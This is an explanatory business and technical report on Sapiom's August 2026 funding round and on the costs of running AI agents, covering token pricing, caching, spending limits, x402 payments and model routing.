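# Sapiom's $35 million funding round and the cost of running AI agents

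## The company and the August 2026 funding round

Sapiom is a San Francisco startup that tries to make AI agents cheaper to run. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and takes actions, such as searching the web or sending a message, until it finishes a task. Sapiom's software sits between agents and the models and paid services they use. On 5 August 2026, Sapiom (2026) announced a $35 million funding round. Dragonfly, a venture capital firm that mostly backs cryptocurrency companies, led the round, and its general partner Haseeb Qureshi is joining Sapiom's board.

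The round is a Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares after the smaller seed round that pays for an early product. Sapiom had raised its seed round six months earlier, and it says the two rounds total $50 million. Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Sapiom, reports the same amounts.

Neither Sapiom nor Sidley disclosed a valuation, the price the round implies for the whole company, so outsiders can't work out how much of Sapiom the new investors own. An investment of $35 million would buy a tenth of a company worth $350 million after the round, or a fifth of one worth $175 million.

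Sapiom has also said little about how it will spend the money. The best hint is its hiring notice for people to work on the rules for choosing between models, the systems that run models on Sapiom's own hardware, and the further training of existing models. All three have more to do with the cost of running agents than with payments, the company's original focus.

### Who invested

Nine of the eleven investors that Sapiom names had already backed the seed round in February. The other two, Dragonfly and VanEck Ventures, are new.

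| Investor | Seed round, February 2026 | Series A, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | not an investor | led the round |
| VanEck Ventures | not an investor | took part |
| Accel | led the round | took part |
| Gradient (Alphabet's fund), Coinbase Ventures, Operator Collective, Formus Capital | took part | took part |
| Anthropic, Okta Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Array Ventures | took part | "continued backing" |

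Anthropic is the surprising name among the investors, because it makes the Claude models and earns money from the bills that Sapiom offers to reduce. Its part in the August round is less clear than the headlines suggest. In its release, Sapiom lists Accel, VanEck and four others as participants, and separately thanks "existing investors", including Anthropic, for their continued backing. The two groups can't simply be new and existing investors, because Accel, Gradient, Coinbase Ventures, Operator Collective and Formus had also invested before. Sidley's list of participants leaves out Anthropic and the three investors thanked alongside it.

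The Next Web's *A startup that slashes AI agent bills just raised $35M* describes Anthropic as "returning for the Series A". That may be right, but the investor lists for the two rounds are equally consistent with Anthropic keeping the shares it bought in February and adding little or nothing. Sapiom does not say how much any single investor put into either round, so Anthropic's stake could be quite small.

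A few individuals also invested in the seed round. Zerbib, the founder, described them as "strategic angels from" Shopify, OpenAI, Vercel, GitHub, Circle and Mercury. Angels invest their own money, so this most likely means current or former employees of those companies. Sidley's February notice shortens the phrase and lists the companies themselves as the angels, which makes OpenAI look like a shareholder, but Zerbib's wording doesn't support that.

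### The basic terms, in one small task

Suppose a shop gives its agent a complaint about a late parcel. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 35 millions de dollars, SAPIOM veut devenir le contrôleur de gestion* (2026), a French article about the round, breaks a simple-looking task into a chain of steps, and the parcel job would follow much the same chain:

1. The agent sends the complaint to a language model, which works out what the customer wants.
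2. The agent searches the shop's order records.
3. A second model reads the records and finds that the parcel left the warehouse on time.
4. The agent queries the courier's tracking service.
5. The first model writes a reply, and the agent sends it to the customer as a text message.

A model call is one request to a language model and its reply. The parcel job has three, in steps 1, 3 and 5. The other steps use tools, which are outside programs or services that the agent can operate. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish, in this case from the complaint to the text message. If the courier's service doesn't respond and the agent tries again, the second attempt is part of the same run and adds to its cost.

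Model makers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. They charge for both input and output, so the shop pays for the complaint and the order records as well as the finished reply. A customer's token bill is the total it pays over a period, usually a month. The bill covers inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The maker pays for training, the earlier process that creates the model.

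The shop can also choose which models to use. Frontier models are the most capable available, and their makers usually sell access only through their own paid services. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A frontier model could handle all three calls in the parcel job, but reading a short order record is easy, and a cheaper open-weight model would probably do it just as well. Much of Sapiom's case for lower bills depends on dividing work between models in this way.

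### From agent payments to cheaper agents

Ilan Zerbib, Sapiom's founder and chief executive, spent the previous decade in consumer refunds and online payments. He was a founder of Earny, whose software looked for price drops and claimed refunds for shoppers. Another company acquired Earny in 2021. Zerbib told Okta, whose venture arm has invested in Sapiom, that he then spent nearly five years leading payments engineering at Shopify, the e-commerce company. There he built Shop Cash and worked on Shop Pay, a checkout service that by his account grew to handle more than $100 billion of sales. Allen's *OpCo PortCo Profile*, written for the seed investor Operator Collective, gives his position at Shopify as director of engineering.

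Zerbib founded Sapiom in 2025 and launched it in February 2026. Some coverage confuses the two dates. The Next Web puts the Series A "11 months after the company launched", but later in the same article says the launch was six months earlier. PYMNTS's *Sapiom Secures $35 Million to Help Companies Control AI Agent Costs* (2026) places the round eleven months after the founding, which would have been around September 2025, and six months after the launch. The difference affects estimates of how fast the company has grown, because Sapiom counts its transactions from the launch.

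The launch came with the seed round. Sidley (2026) puts that round at $15.75 million, which Sapiom and most reporters now round down to $15 million. (The same notice describes Sapiom as a maker of AI assistants for the financial services industry. That fits neither the product nor anything Zerbib wrote about it at the time.)

In February, Sapiom's pitch was about access. Zerbib (2026), in *Sapiom Raises $15.75M to Give AI Agents Trusted Access*, argued that agents could already do useful work but had no way to pay for what it required. An agent could write a program but couldn't buy the computing power to run it. His later example is a support agent that has solved a customer's problem and needs to confirm it by text message, which costs one cent. Nobody will build a checkout page for a one-cent purchase or wait to approve it, so the team gives the agent a shared login with a spending limit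 and hopes nothing goes wrong.

Sapiom offered a single account through which an agent could buy many services. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sapiom reels in $15.75M to equip AI agents with payment features* (2026), the first version included pay-as-you-go tools such as web search, access to more than 400 AI models, and a budget for each tool. The product promised some savings, since a developer whose agent needed a database a few times a month could avoid a large upfront commitment. But Zerbib did not promise in the February post to lower the cost of the models themselves.

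By August, lower cost had become Sapiom's main promise. In its release, the company listed cost as the first barrier it was addressing, and Zerbib told reporters about a roughly tenfold cut in one customer's bill. In a founder's letter published the same day as the release (Sapiom, 2026), he traces the change to a customer that was running 34,000 agents every day. Besides dealing with payments, that customer's engineers had to keep agents going after failures, control what each one could reach, and track every dollar. Zerbib concluded that they were rebuilding by hand the infrastructure that any company with thousands of agents would need.

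The founder gave this account on the day of a funding announcement, and it makes the company's path look straighter than it probably was. A post from 11 June shows an intermediate stage. In *Sapiom Acquires Fewsats to Accelerate the Execution Engine for AI*, Zerbib (2026) announced that Sapiom had bought Fewsats, a small company that handles payments for AI agents, including payments of less than a cent. Fewsats' founder, Jordi Montes, joined Sapiom to lead payments. The post already called Sapiom an "execution platform" and mentioned routing, eight weeks before the company announced its Router.

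Sapiom is still in the payments business. Its company page, which mentions the Series A and so dates from August or later, has the heading "Payment infrastructure for a world of agents." The lead investor, Dragonfly, fits the payments side of the business at least as well as the cost-cutting side. In the letter, Zerbib praises Dragonfly for understanding "programmable money", and Sapiom built its payments partly on x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose venture arm invested in both rounds.

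### What Sapiom sells, and at what scale

Sapiom launched three products alongside the round. Router sends each of an agent's model calls to a model that suits it, instead of sending them all to the most expensive one. Agent Studio is a workspace on the developer's computer for building and testing agents. Runtime hosts finished agents, records each step, and recovers automatically when a step fails.

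The company says it has processed more than 270 million transactions in the six months since launch (about 1.5 million a day), but neither the release nor the letter defines a transaction. In February Zerbib used the word for any purchase an agent makes through Sapiom, with a vendor and an outcome attached, so a single paid model call or web search may well count as one. If so, the parcel job above would produce several transactions each run, and 270 million is much less impressive than it would be for a card network.

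The second figure appears in two versions. It is "more than 100,000 agents running daily" in the press release on Sapiom's website, but more than 100,000 agent *runs* per day in Zerbib's letter. One agent can run many times in a day, so 100,000 runs could come from 10,000 agents that each run ten times. PYMNTS, which worked from the copy of the release on the newswire Business Wire, also reports runs.

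The release mentions "tens of millions of real agent executions", which counts against reading the 100,000 a day as runs. Sapiom's documentation uses "execution" to mean a run, and a steady 100,000 runs a day since launch would total only about 18 million. But "tens of millions" is loose language in a hiring notice, and runs are the more modest claim, so runs are still the safer reading.

Sapiom's daily run count is a poor guide to how much inference passes through the company, which is the quantity that matters most for its claims about cost. Its documentation defines an agent as a "controlled, deployable multi-step automation" and marks the use of Router within a run as optional. A run that fetches a web page and files the result could therefore count toward the total without making any model call through Router. Companies can also send model calls straight to Router from their own software,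 and Sapiom doesn't treat those as part of any run.

Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor news article *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* that Sapiom has "a few thousand" customers, but he doesn't say how many of them pay. Use is probably very uneven among them. If the customer with 34,000 agents still runs each of them at least once a day, it alone would account for at least a third of 100,000 daily runs, and the rest would average a few dozen runs each at most. Sapiom has published no revenue figure that would show how much of its income comes from a few large accounts.

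## Why AI agents are expensive to run

The parcel job needs only three model calls, but an agent that fixes a software bug may need dozens or hundreds. The agent's cost can grow much faster than the number of calls, because a language model keeps no memory between them. On every call, the agent must resend the whole history, including its instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the result of every search or command.

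For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 4,265 everyday sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A session averaged about 84 model calls, and the input usually grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens from one call to the next. On a typical call, the model received about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 tokens of new text, and wrote 214 tokens in reply.

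### How the input grows

Let c be the length of the opening text, meaning the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request. Let d be the text that each step adds, which is the model's reply plus whatever the tool returned. The first call then has an input of c tokens, the second c + d, the third c + 2d, and so on. Over n calls the total is:

total input = n·c + d·n(n−1)/2

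The first term covers the opening text, which the agent sends n times. The second covers the text added at each step. The agent resends the text from the first step n−1 times, the text from the second step n−2 times, and so on down to one, for a total of n(n−1)/2.

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, starting with 10,000 tokens of text and adding 2,000 at each step. Both sizes are realistic. The tool descriptions that let a Claude model operate a web browser take up about 6,600 tokens by themselves, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Over the whole run, the opening text would account for 500,000 input tokens and the additions for 2.45 million, a total of 2.95 million. Only 108,000 of these tokens would be new, and the model would have already processed the rest at least once.

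Long runs are disproportionately expensive because the second term grows with the square of n. Doubling the number of calls from 50 to 100 multiplies the total by 3.7, to 10.9 million tokens. *Green SARC* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form, and *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives a simpler version that omits the opening text.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with ordinary chat in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 real software problems. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a task as a chat about code, and most of the extra tokens were input. The models are now old, but agents still use the same loop, which produces the repeated input.

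### What the repeated text costs

Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the full input price, the 2.95 million tokens in the example cost $23.60, of which new text accounts for only 86 cents.

Prompt caching removes most of the rest. When a model processes a text, it computes intermediate numbers for each token. The provider can store those numbers and reload them when a later call opens with exactly the same text, so the model only has to process what follows. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs far less, a fortieth of the normal price on Fable 5.2.

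A call can therefore include charges for cache reads, cache writes, uncached input, and output. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price and adds the results. In the example, the agent writes all 108,000 new tokens to the cache once, which costs $1.08 at the five-minute rate of $10 per million reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Reading the other 2.84 million tokens from the cache costs 57 cents. The input for the whole run costs $1.65 instead of $23.60.

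The table repeats the calculation for other models. Franzen also gives the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and the prices of OpenAI's newest model come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differed in price only for cache reads. All prices are per million tokens, and cache writes are at the rate for the shortest storage time.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | Example input, no caching | Example input, with caching |
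|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | $10 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50 | $29.50 | $4.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | $10 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $50 | $29.50 | $2.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $23.60 | $1.65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | $23.60 | $2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $11.80 | $1.11 |

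On Anthropic's top model, the cached run costs about 60% less than it did when Sapiom announced its funding round in August. Most of that fall came on 1 September, when Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by three quarters. The developer who writes as paddo priced ten days of personal Claude Code logs and found that cache reads had made up 67% of the cost on Fable 5, and output 12%. The cut reduced the cost of the same work by 43%. Sapiom's customers measured their summer savings against the old prices, so a new customer with well-cached agents would probably save less.

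Even with caching, repeated text is usually the largest cost. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues priced, cache reads made up 59.5% of the total cost, even though they were charged at about a tenth of the rate for normal input. New input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%. The median session cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70 because a few very long sessions cost far more. One in a hundred cost $178 or more.

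### How agents lose the discount

The $1.65 assumes that caching works on every call. A change near the start of the text, such as an updated time of day in the instructions, makes everything after it count as new. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), which tested caching on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore recommends putting material that changes at the end of the instructions. Switching models partway through a run, as a router may do, also loses the cache.

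Delays also raise the cost. If the agent in the example waits ten minutes for a person's approval before its last call, a five-minute cache expires and the agent must store 106,000 tokens again. The delay adds $1.04 to an input cost of $1.65. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of all input tokens came from the cache, and that most of the misses occurred while the agent was waiting for its user. Even so, because of the misses, the models reprocessed 3.8 times as many tokens as the developers and tools had newly supplied.

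An agent can also shorten its history by dropping old steps or replacing them with a summary, so that total input grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. But as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes, caching lowers the price of repeated text without reducing the number of tokens processed, so a method that saves tokens doesn't always save money. Suppose the agent in the example keeps its opening text and only the latest 20,000 tokens of history. Its total input falls by more than half, to 1.39 million tokens. But after the first eleven calls, the history starts at a different point each time, so the cache covers only the opening text. The input then costs about $6.66, four times as much as sending the full history. Summarizing the history only occasionally avoids most of this problem, and coding agents generally do this. About a tenth of the sessions in *TraceLab* included at least one such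 summary.

### Output, retries and tools

The $1.65 covers only input. Replies in *TraceLab* averaged about 520 tokens. At 500 tokens per call, the example run produces 25,000 output tokens, which cost $1.00 on Fable 5.2 and bring the total to $2.65. A company that ran 34,000 agents, like the customer in Zerbib's letter, would pay about $90,000 a day if each of them did one such run. (Most of that customer's agents probably do much smaller jobs.)

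Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers bill this reasoning at the output rate, even when they hide it from the customer. In the Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, reasoning made up 41% of output tokens, and the logs contained it only in encrypted form.

Developers can control how much a model reasons with an effort setting, which can affect the cost of a task more than the price per token does. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at high effort on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a real project would accept a model's code. At maximum effort, it averaged $44.70 per task and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token for ordinary input and output, but at maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task to match Fable's high-effort score.

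A failed step costs more than the one extra call needed to retry it, because the error message stays in the history that the agent sends with every later call. Ten extra steps in the example would raise the number of calls by 20% and the total input by 40%. If the whole run fails, the customer still pays for it and pays again for the next attempt.

This makes the cost of a task hard to predict. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each problem four times. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Success rates rose slightly between the cheapest attempt and the next cheapest, then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than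 on the 230 that all of them solved, probably because they could not reliably detect that a task was beyond them and stop. They were also poor at predicting their own token use, and their estimates were consistently too low.

Paid tools are a smaller expense, at least at list prices. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists the same rate. OpenAI charges between 3 cents and $1.92 for a 20-minute session on a computer where the agent can run code, depending on the computer's memory.

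The text a tool returns can cost far more than the tool itself. Anthropic doesn't charge for fetching a document from the web, but it estimates that a research paper PDF contains about 125,000 tokens. If the agent in the example fetched one in step 10, storing it in the cache would cost $1.25, and re-reading it in the 39 calls after that would cost another 98 cents. Together, these charges would more than double the run's input cost.

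### How companies reacted in 2026

Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* that an unexpected AI expense had "materially altered a business decision" at 62% of organizations over the past year. Goldman did not name the source, but the figures match the survey that journalists cite most often on this subject. Mavvrik, which sells software for controlling AI costs, conducted that survey of 396 enterprises in April and May with the research firm Benchmarkit.

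According to Goldman, 40% of that 62% had to take the matter to their board, 33% imposed emergency spending freezes and 25% delayed or cancelled an AI project. Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives the same percentages as shares of all the organizations. The share of all companies that delayed or cancelled a project is therefore 25% by Mavvrik's account and about 16% by Goldman's. Mavvrik should know its own data, but CFO Dive (2026), which interviewed Mavvrik's chief executive, interprets the percentages as Goldman does. Either way, Mavvrik's headline claim that one in four companies "cancelled a program" is too strong, because the figure includes delays.

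The survey also covers much more than agents. Data platforms, which store and process companies' data, were the most common source of surprise costs, and CFO Dive reports that 43% of companies named tokens as a top source. Only 11% of the organizations could predict their AI spending to within 10%, down from 15% a year earlier. This is consistent with agents' costs varying as much as Bai and colleagues found.

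In a larger survey run at about the same time and published in June, KPMG (2026) questioned 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Only 7% said they had established a return on their AI investment, and a third named limited understanding of usage costs as a challenge in deploying agents. PPC Land (2026) reports from the same survey that nearly half had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of agents after running costs began to exceed the value produced, which is the most direct evidence that the cost of agents is holding companies back.

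The 7% counts only companies with established returns from AI, and many of the others had not got far enough to know. Companies still plan to spend on AI. In KPMG's June survey, planned spending averaged $188 million per organization, almost unchanged from the previous quarter. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on answers from July and August, showed it rising.

Other signs of strain are more anecdotal. Albergotti reports that in May, Uber's chief operating officer described AI costs as "harder to justify" than expected. He also cites a prediction by the research firm Forrester that enterprises would postpone a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027. Total spending could still grow if that happened, since a company can postpone part of a larger budget.

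In the best-known forecast, from June 2025, Gartner, another research firm, predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The Next Web cites it in support of Sapiom's pitch because Gartner listed rising costs among the main reasons. The deadline is still a year away, so it's too early to know whether the prediction was right. Gartner (2026) predicted in August that AI spending would more than double to $5.6 trillion by 2030, and one of its analysts blamed lost value on "cost creep due to human factors".

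McKinsey describes firms that used up a year's AI budget within months and had to renegotiate their contracts in a hurry. The Next Web says some employers now cap what their staff can spend on AI, though it names none. Chris Clark, a founder of the routing company OpenRouter, told Goldman that until recently "No one had any budgets in place". A monthly cap on each employee may not help much with agents, because by Goldman's account an agent can spend thousands of dollars while a developer is at lunch.

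## Checking budgets and permissions before an agent acts

One of Sapiom's customers, which ran thousands of agents, asked its team how many had run the day before and what they had cost. According to Sapiom, the team could come up with only a total, $12,000, and couldn't trace it to particular agents or purchases. The team also couldn't see which tasks had succeeded, or how often an agent had retried the same failed step. (The customer was probably Polsia, a startup whose bill Albergotti says later fell to about $100,000 a month.)

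Ordinary monitoring would have solved that problem. Monitoring software logs each call and reports the spending afterward, so the team would have learned the next morning where the $12,000 went. Sapiom also keeps these records, but it checks each action before the agent takes it. This check could have stopped the spending at $5,000 if someone had set that limit.

### The $8 article

Sapiom illustrates the check with a research agent that finds the article it needs behind a paywall, at a price of $8. Normally, Sapiom argues, the agent either stops and waits for a person, or uses a credential that would let it spend far more than $8. Sapiom's alternative is a mandate, its word for the limits a team sets on what an agent may use, spend and do without approval. Together with the procedure in Sapiom's *Governance*, the example runs as follows:

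1. The team sets the mandate before the agent starts work.
2. The agent reaches the paywall and asks to buy the article.
3. Sapiom checks which agent is asking, what it wants to buy, and whether the purchase fits the limits.
4. If it fits, the agent gets the article and Sapiom attaches the authorization to the receipt. Otherwise Sapiom blocks the purchase and sends the agent an error.
5. Sapiom records the attempt, including the agent's name, the cost and the result of the check.

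A mandate is a set of rules. According to Sapiom's *Setting Up Rules*, a team can cap spending per run, day, week or month, and can also cap the number of requests or tokens. The example in Sapiom's *Create a new rule* limits an agent to $10 in any 24 hours. Under that rule, an agent that had spent $1.50 in the past 24 hours could buy the $8 article, but one that had spent $3 could not. A second rule could limit the size of any single payment.

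The customer's own code has to handle a refusal, for example by telling the agent to look for a free source or by alerting a member of staff. In February, SiliconANGLE reported that a team could also let an agent continue past its limit while Sapiom alerted the administrators. That keeps a small overrun from interrupting important work, but the limit then only triggers a warning.

The check on who is acting looks like the weakest part. Sapiom's *Agents & Identity* describes an agent's identity as an optional label that the customer's code supplies and can change for a single request. A $10 rule for the research agent therefore works only if the code labels the agent's purchases correctly. A bug, or an agent that can edit its own code, could charge them to another agent, although a limit covering all agents would still count them. Sapiom's newer developer reference describes firmer controls,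 in which Sapiom issues keys with selected permissions. A user's key works only for that user's payment cards and transactions, and it can't cancel a card's budget.

The payments company Stripe also checks agents' purchases in advance. Its *Issuing for agents* describes cards that trigger an authorization request for every attempted purchase before the charge goes through. A business can set limits per purchase and per month. Sapiom's example omits a card with a $10 limit per purchase, which would handle the $8 article about as well as a mandate.

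### Paying one cent with x402

Cards work much less well for Zerbib's other example, the support agent that needs to send a one-cent text message. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, lists high fixed fees, the need to create an account, and slow settlement as the main obstacles. Online card processing commonly carries a fixed fee of 30 cents, which is thirty times the price of the message. Businesses usually avoid the fee by buying credit in advance, but then someone has to open and fund an account with every supplier the agent might need.

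With x402, software can pay for a single request without opening an account. The standard takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago and hardly anyone used. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* and a guide from MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, describe the same exchange. For the text message, it would go like this:

1. The agent asks the messaging service to send the text.
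2. The service replies with code 402 and a quote. The quote gives the price, the currency, the payment network, the address to pay, and how long the offer lasts.
3. The agent's software signs an authorization to move exactly one cent to that address. It then repeats the original request with the signature attached.
4. The service verifies the signature, collects the payment and sends the text. Its reply includes a reference number for the payment.

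In step 4, the service can collect the payment through a facilitator, a company that checks and settles x402 payments for sellers. Buyers often pay in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Blockchains normally charge a fee for each transfer, which Circle says can make payments below one cent uneconomical. Circle and others therefore offer payment methods that don't charge the buyer this fee.

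Sapiom's check fits between steps 2 and 3. In Sapiom's *Reauthorize a transaction with x402 payment data*, the customer's software forwards the seller's quote to Sapiom, which authorizes the transaction again before the agent pays. This is a good moment to apply a mandate, because the quote gives an exact price and the agent hasn't paid yet. The sample quote is for $10.50 and expires after five minutes. Sapiom also has its own facilitator service for verifying payments.

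The standard doesn't include a budget, so without something like a mandate, the agent could sign every quote it received. The standard also works only with sellers that support it. Sapiom has to pay other sellers another way, presumably through its own accounts, since it tells customers they don't need to open any.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines both complements this arrangement and competes with it. Mastercard (2026) announced the service on 10 June to handle automated payments as small as a fraction of a cent, settled through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins. The release lists Sapiom as one of 32 "initial participants and supporters", a phrase that doesn't distinguish companies using the service from those endorsing it. In the release, Zerbib says that Mastercard handles settlement while Sapiom handles "runtime, execution and access to the machine economy". But Mastercard's service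 also lets organizations set authorization rules and spending limits, so the companies' roles overlap more than Zerbib suggests.

### Budgets when the price is unknown

The article and the text message have fixed prices, but the cost of a model call depends on how much the model writes. This makes a strict budget hard to enforce when one or more agents make many calls at once.

Suppose a team has $10 left in its budget and its agents start 20 calls at once, each of which could cost up to $1. A system that checks only past spending admits all 20, because $10 is still available at each check, and the calls could cost $20 in total. If the calls ran one after another, the system would refuse new calls once spending reached the limit, so the team would overspend by less than $1.

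The alternative is to reserve each call's maximum cost before it starts. The system sets aside $1 for the first call, leaving $9, and another $1 for the second, leaving $8. The tenth call leaves nothing, so the system refuses the other ten. If a call then costs only 30 cents, the system returns 70 cents to the budget. Filling stations do the same when they place a hold on a payment card for the price of a full tank before the driver starts pumping.

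Some large providers check only past spending. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* says that Cloudflare records a call's cost after the call ends, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a system that blocks a developer's next request after they have passed the cap.

Reserving money before each call can block calls that the team could have afforded. If all 20 calls had cost 30 cents, the total would have been only $6. The problem gets worse when the maximum is far above the typical cost. *The Hidden Cost of max_tokens*, by the developer timetobuildbob, describes a program whose replies averaged about 200 tokens, while the default maximum for its model was 64,000. OpenRouter, the company that carried the calls, reserved 96 cents for each one, so by the developer's calculation a $10 daily budget allowed about 10 calls.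 Lowering the maximum to 4,096 tokens raised that to about 166. If OpenRouter returned the unused money after each call, these numbers would limit only the calls in progress at one time. Setting the maximum too low also wastes money, because the model may stop in the middle of an answer that the customer still has to pay for.

Sapiom discloses part of its method. According to Sapiom's *AI Model Access*, the customer must state the maximum length of the reply and authorize the maximum cost for that length, but pays only for the tokens the model generates. Sapiom's *Create a new transaction* shows that a transaction record can also begin with an estimated cost, which the actual cost later replaces. Sapiom blocks any transaction that "would exceed" a limit, which suggests that it counts the new call as well as past spending.

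Even so, all 20 calls could pass, because each $1 maximum fits within the remaining $10. Spending stays within the budget only if Sapiom subtracts each authorized maximum before checking the next call, and Sapiom doesn't say in its documentation whether it does. A rule can add up payments or transaction costs, but Sapiom doesn't specify whether either total includes calls still running. The sample Router request in Sapiom's *Reduce your agent costs in minutes* sets no maximum length, so Sapiom must either choose one or go without. A customer that needs a hard limit should test the budget with a burst of calls before relying on it.

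### What Sapiom records

Sapiom gives every run an ID and keeps an execution record. In the founder's letter, it promises that the record shows each step's cost, duration, outcome and number of retries. But *Inspect a run*, part of Sapiom's developer documentation, states that the system can't currently assign a dollar cost to individual steps, and that the dashboard shows only the charge for the whole run.

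Even that would have been a great improvement for the customer with the $12,000 day. Charges for each run would have shown which agents spent the money, and the list of repeated attempts would have shown where they got stuck. Finding the cost of a particular failed step would have taken more effort, but Sapiom records a cost for each paid transaction, so a developer could probably match the transactions to the steps by hand.

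The record also includes each step's inputs and outputs, along with any logs and error messages. This helps a developer find out why an agent failed, but it may expose customers' names, private documents or company data. Sapiom warns developers not to store secrets in the record. It redacts the material when it displays a record, so its stored copy may contain more than the developer sees.

### What a budget can't prevent

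A purchase can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. The $8 article might be irrelevant or available free elsewhere, or a malicious web page might have led the agent to buy it. Sapiom's rules cover the seller, the amount and the number of purchases, so they don't show whether the agent needed the article. Google introduced AP2, a payment protocol for agents, in 2025. Its designers raise the same problem for sellers, who need to know whether an agent's request reflects what its user wanted. AP2 uses the term "mandate" for a signed digital document that records the user's authority, which the seller can check, while Sapiom uses it for a group of settings in the customer's account.

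A company also needs a limit on total spending, because 1,200 agents with a limit of $10 a day each could together spend $12,000 a day. A limit that is too tight can waste money. The 50-call run described earlier costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2, so a $2.50 cap would stop it just before the end, and the customer would pay for most of the run without getting a finished task.

The rules apply only to actions that pass through Sapiom. If the agent has a direct login to a supplier, or permission to delete files in the company's own systems, Sapiom can't block what it does there. A customer has to remove that access to get the full benefit.

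That makes the customer more dependent on Sapiom. If all model calls go through Sapiom's servers and those servers fail, every agent stops, even when the models are working. Setting up Router requires changing two lines of code, so a customer that has kept its own account with a model maker could switch back quickly. But its agents would then run without Sapiom's limits until the service recovered.

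Sapiom also handles a lot of its customers' data. Because an agent resends its history with every call, a single call can contain everything the agent has read so far. Calls through the AI Model Access service go from Sapiom to OpenRouter and then to the model's provider, so a customer with confidential data has at least three companies to vet.

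## How a router chooses a model

A mandate can stop an agent from overspending, but it doesn't make individual model calls cheaper. Sapiom's Router is meant to do that by choosing, for each call, the cheapest model that will do the work well enough.

For a request x, let c_i(x) be the expected cost of model i, and let q_i(x) be the predicted quality of its answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be the lowest quality the customer will accept. The router then follows this rule:

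among the allowed models with q_i(x) ≥ t, choose the one with the lowest c_i(x)

Suppose the shop in the parcel example sets t at 0.95 and allows three models, which cost 0.1, 1 and 5 cents per call. For reading the order record, the router predicts quality scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, so it picks the cheapest model. For writing the reply, it predicts 0.80, 0.96 and 0.99, so it picks the 1-cent model. If no model reaches 0.95, the router needs a fallback, typically the strongest model.

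This rule doesn't always spend money where it helps most. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give an example with two equally common kinds of request. A stronger model would raise the quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the other, at the same extra cost. With a threshold of 0.80, the router pays for the first upgrade, which achieves almost nothing, and skips the second. A better rule is to use the large model when

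v · (q_large − q_small) ≥ c_large − c_small

where v is the amount of money the router will spend per unit of quality, set so that average quality meets the customer's target. A fixed threshold is only a rough substitute for this.

A target for average quality can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues give another example, in which a cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly but gets every question of one type, about drug interactions, wrong. A router that sends everything to that model still meets a 99% target. They therefore suggest a separate target for each kind of request that matters.

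### Predicting quality before there is an answer

In practice, q_i(x) is hard to estimate because the router has to predict the quality of an answer that no model has written yet. The prompt's length is a poor guide. "Is this contract valid?" is four words but may require legal expertise, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy.

A router's predictions can also be right on average and still save little money. Suppose a small model answers 90% of requests correctly and a large one 99%, but the router can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones. It gives the small model a 90% chance of answering correctly every time, which is right on average. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it has to send 89% of requests to the large model. Even if the small model costs 1/25 as much, the customer saves only about 11% compared with sending everything to the large model. To save much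 more at the same accuracy, the router has to identify which requests are easy.

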